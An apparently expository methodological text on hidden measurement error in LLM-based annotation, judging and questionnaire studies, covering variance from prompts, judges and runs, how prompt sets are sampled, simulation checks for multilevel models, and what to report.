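Many studies use one language model to grade the output of another, which adds a source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) fits a mixed model with terms for items, prompt versions, temperatures, models and their pairings. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones.

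In the safety application, three language models judged 141 responses. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the error variance of the average rating. Prompt effects shared by all the judges accounted for less than 0.5 percent, while prompt effects that varied by judge accounted for 12.4 percent. If the same is true of questionnaires, most of the prompt effect is in u_mp, the part that varies by model, and it does not cancel when language models are compared.

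Collecting more items does not remove such errors. Messing calculated 95 percent intervals from one judge and one prompt on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78 percent of the time, because they narrowed around the result for one configuration. In the safety application, using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. The full design cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost.

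*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found the same pattern in a measure of whether language models internally distinguish tests from real use. The reliability of a comparison between four models would reach only 0.021 with one prompt pair and unlimited items, but 0.541 with unlimited prompt pairs and the number of items unchanged.

### Are the prompts a sample of anything?

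The formula for the error variance treats the prompts as random draws from a larger set, but in practice researchers write them or have a language model paraphrase an original. From ten paraphrases of one sentence, we can learn about paraphrases of that sentence, but perhaps little about how another research team would have worded the question.

The choice of prompt versions can determine the estimated prompt variance. Messing requires all versions to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring constant. On MMLU, four versions that did so accounted for 2.7 percent of the error variance. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies were cut off. Including it and scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70 percent. Each figure is correct for its own set of prompts, so a prompt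 variance means little without a rule for which prompts to include.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting strategies as draws from those in common use. This at least identifies the population being sampled, but three draws give only a rough estimate of how much the strategies vary. A standard deviation estimated from three values has a 95 percent interval from about half the estimate to six times it.

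Crossing a few components produces many prompts, but few of them are independent. Suppose the prompt variance of 0.5 comes equally from four components like those in the 625-prompt design, and their effects add up. Each component contributes 0.125 and has five versions, so averaging over all 625 prompts leaves an error variance of 4 × 0.125 / 5, or 0.1. Treating the prompts as 625 independent draws would give 0.0008. Ten prompts, each with newly written versions of every component, would have an error variance of 0.05, half that of the 625 crossed prompts. Noël had this problem with 36 prompt pairs, built by crossing six framings of a test with six of ordinary use. The reliability was 0.63 when the pairs were treated as independent draws and 0.26 when the analysis accounted for the crossing.

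Researchers could define a set of prompts by collecting the templates from published questionnaire studies, or questions that users have asked, and then draw from it at random. If they can't define a set, the average position is only the language model's average over the listed prompts. In the example with ten prompts, the standard error of that average is only 0.03, because the prompts are no longer a source of error. But a second team with its own ten prompts would be estimating a different quantity. Even if both teams had drawn from the same set, the difference between their averages for one language model would have a standard deviation of about 0.32.

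An average position can also hide differences between prompts. If a language model's position is 1 under half of the prompts and −1 under the rest, its average is 0, which doesn't describe its answers under any of them.

### A simulation before the real fit

Before collecting data, a researcher can simulate the planned study to test whether it could recover known variances. For a plan with 12 language models, 10 prompts, 5 runs in a shared context and 30 items, the researcher draws 12 average positions with variance 1, 120 prompt shifts with variance 0.5 and 600 run shifts with variance 0.1, and chooses plausible difficulties and discriminations. The two-parameter curve then gives a probability for each of the 18,000 cells, and a random draw turns each probability into a 1 or a 0. The researcher fits the multilevel model to this table exactly as planned for the real one, and repeats this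 200 times with new draws.

The average estimates should be close to 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and about 190 of the 200 intervals for each variance should contain the true value. Fewer than about 184 would point to a problem with the design, the priors or the program. Fox reports a similar check on one simulated table, with 2,500 students in 50 groups and 20 yes-or-no items. The true variances were 1 within groups and 0.5 between them, and the estimates were 0.98 and 0.48. Few studies have 50 language models, so their estimates will usually be less precise.

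A second set of simulations should use a prompt variance of zero. Estimated variances can't be negative, so noise alone pushes them above zero. Hung simulated 200 studies in which the format had no effect, and the format's estimated share of the variance still averaged 28 percent and exceeded 36.5 percent in one study out of twenty. The estimate from the real data, 87.6 percent, is far above that, but a result of 30 percent would have been no evidence of a format effect. Another useful check is to add item-by-prompt effects to the simulated answers and leave them out of the fit, to see how much less accurate the estimated positions become.

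### What to report

- The numbers of language models, developers, prompts, runs and items, and whether each run used one context or a fresh one for each item.
- The full text of every prompt, the rule that decided which prompts to include, and which components they share.
- The estimated variances for models, prompts and runs, with intervals and priors, and whether the fit included item-by-prompt effects.
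- Each language model's average position with two standard errors, one for the listed prompts only and one for new prompts from the same set, along with its position under each prompt.
- Refusals and unusable answers by language model and prompt. In Hung's data, 92 percent of answers were usable in one format and 72 percent in another.
- The simulation results, including those with the prompt variance set to zero.
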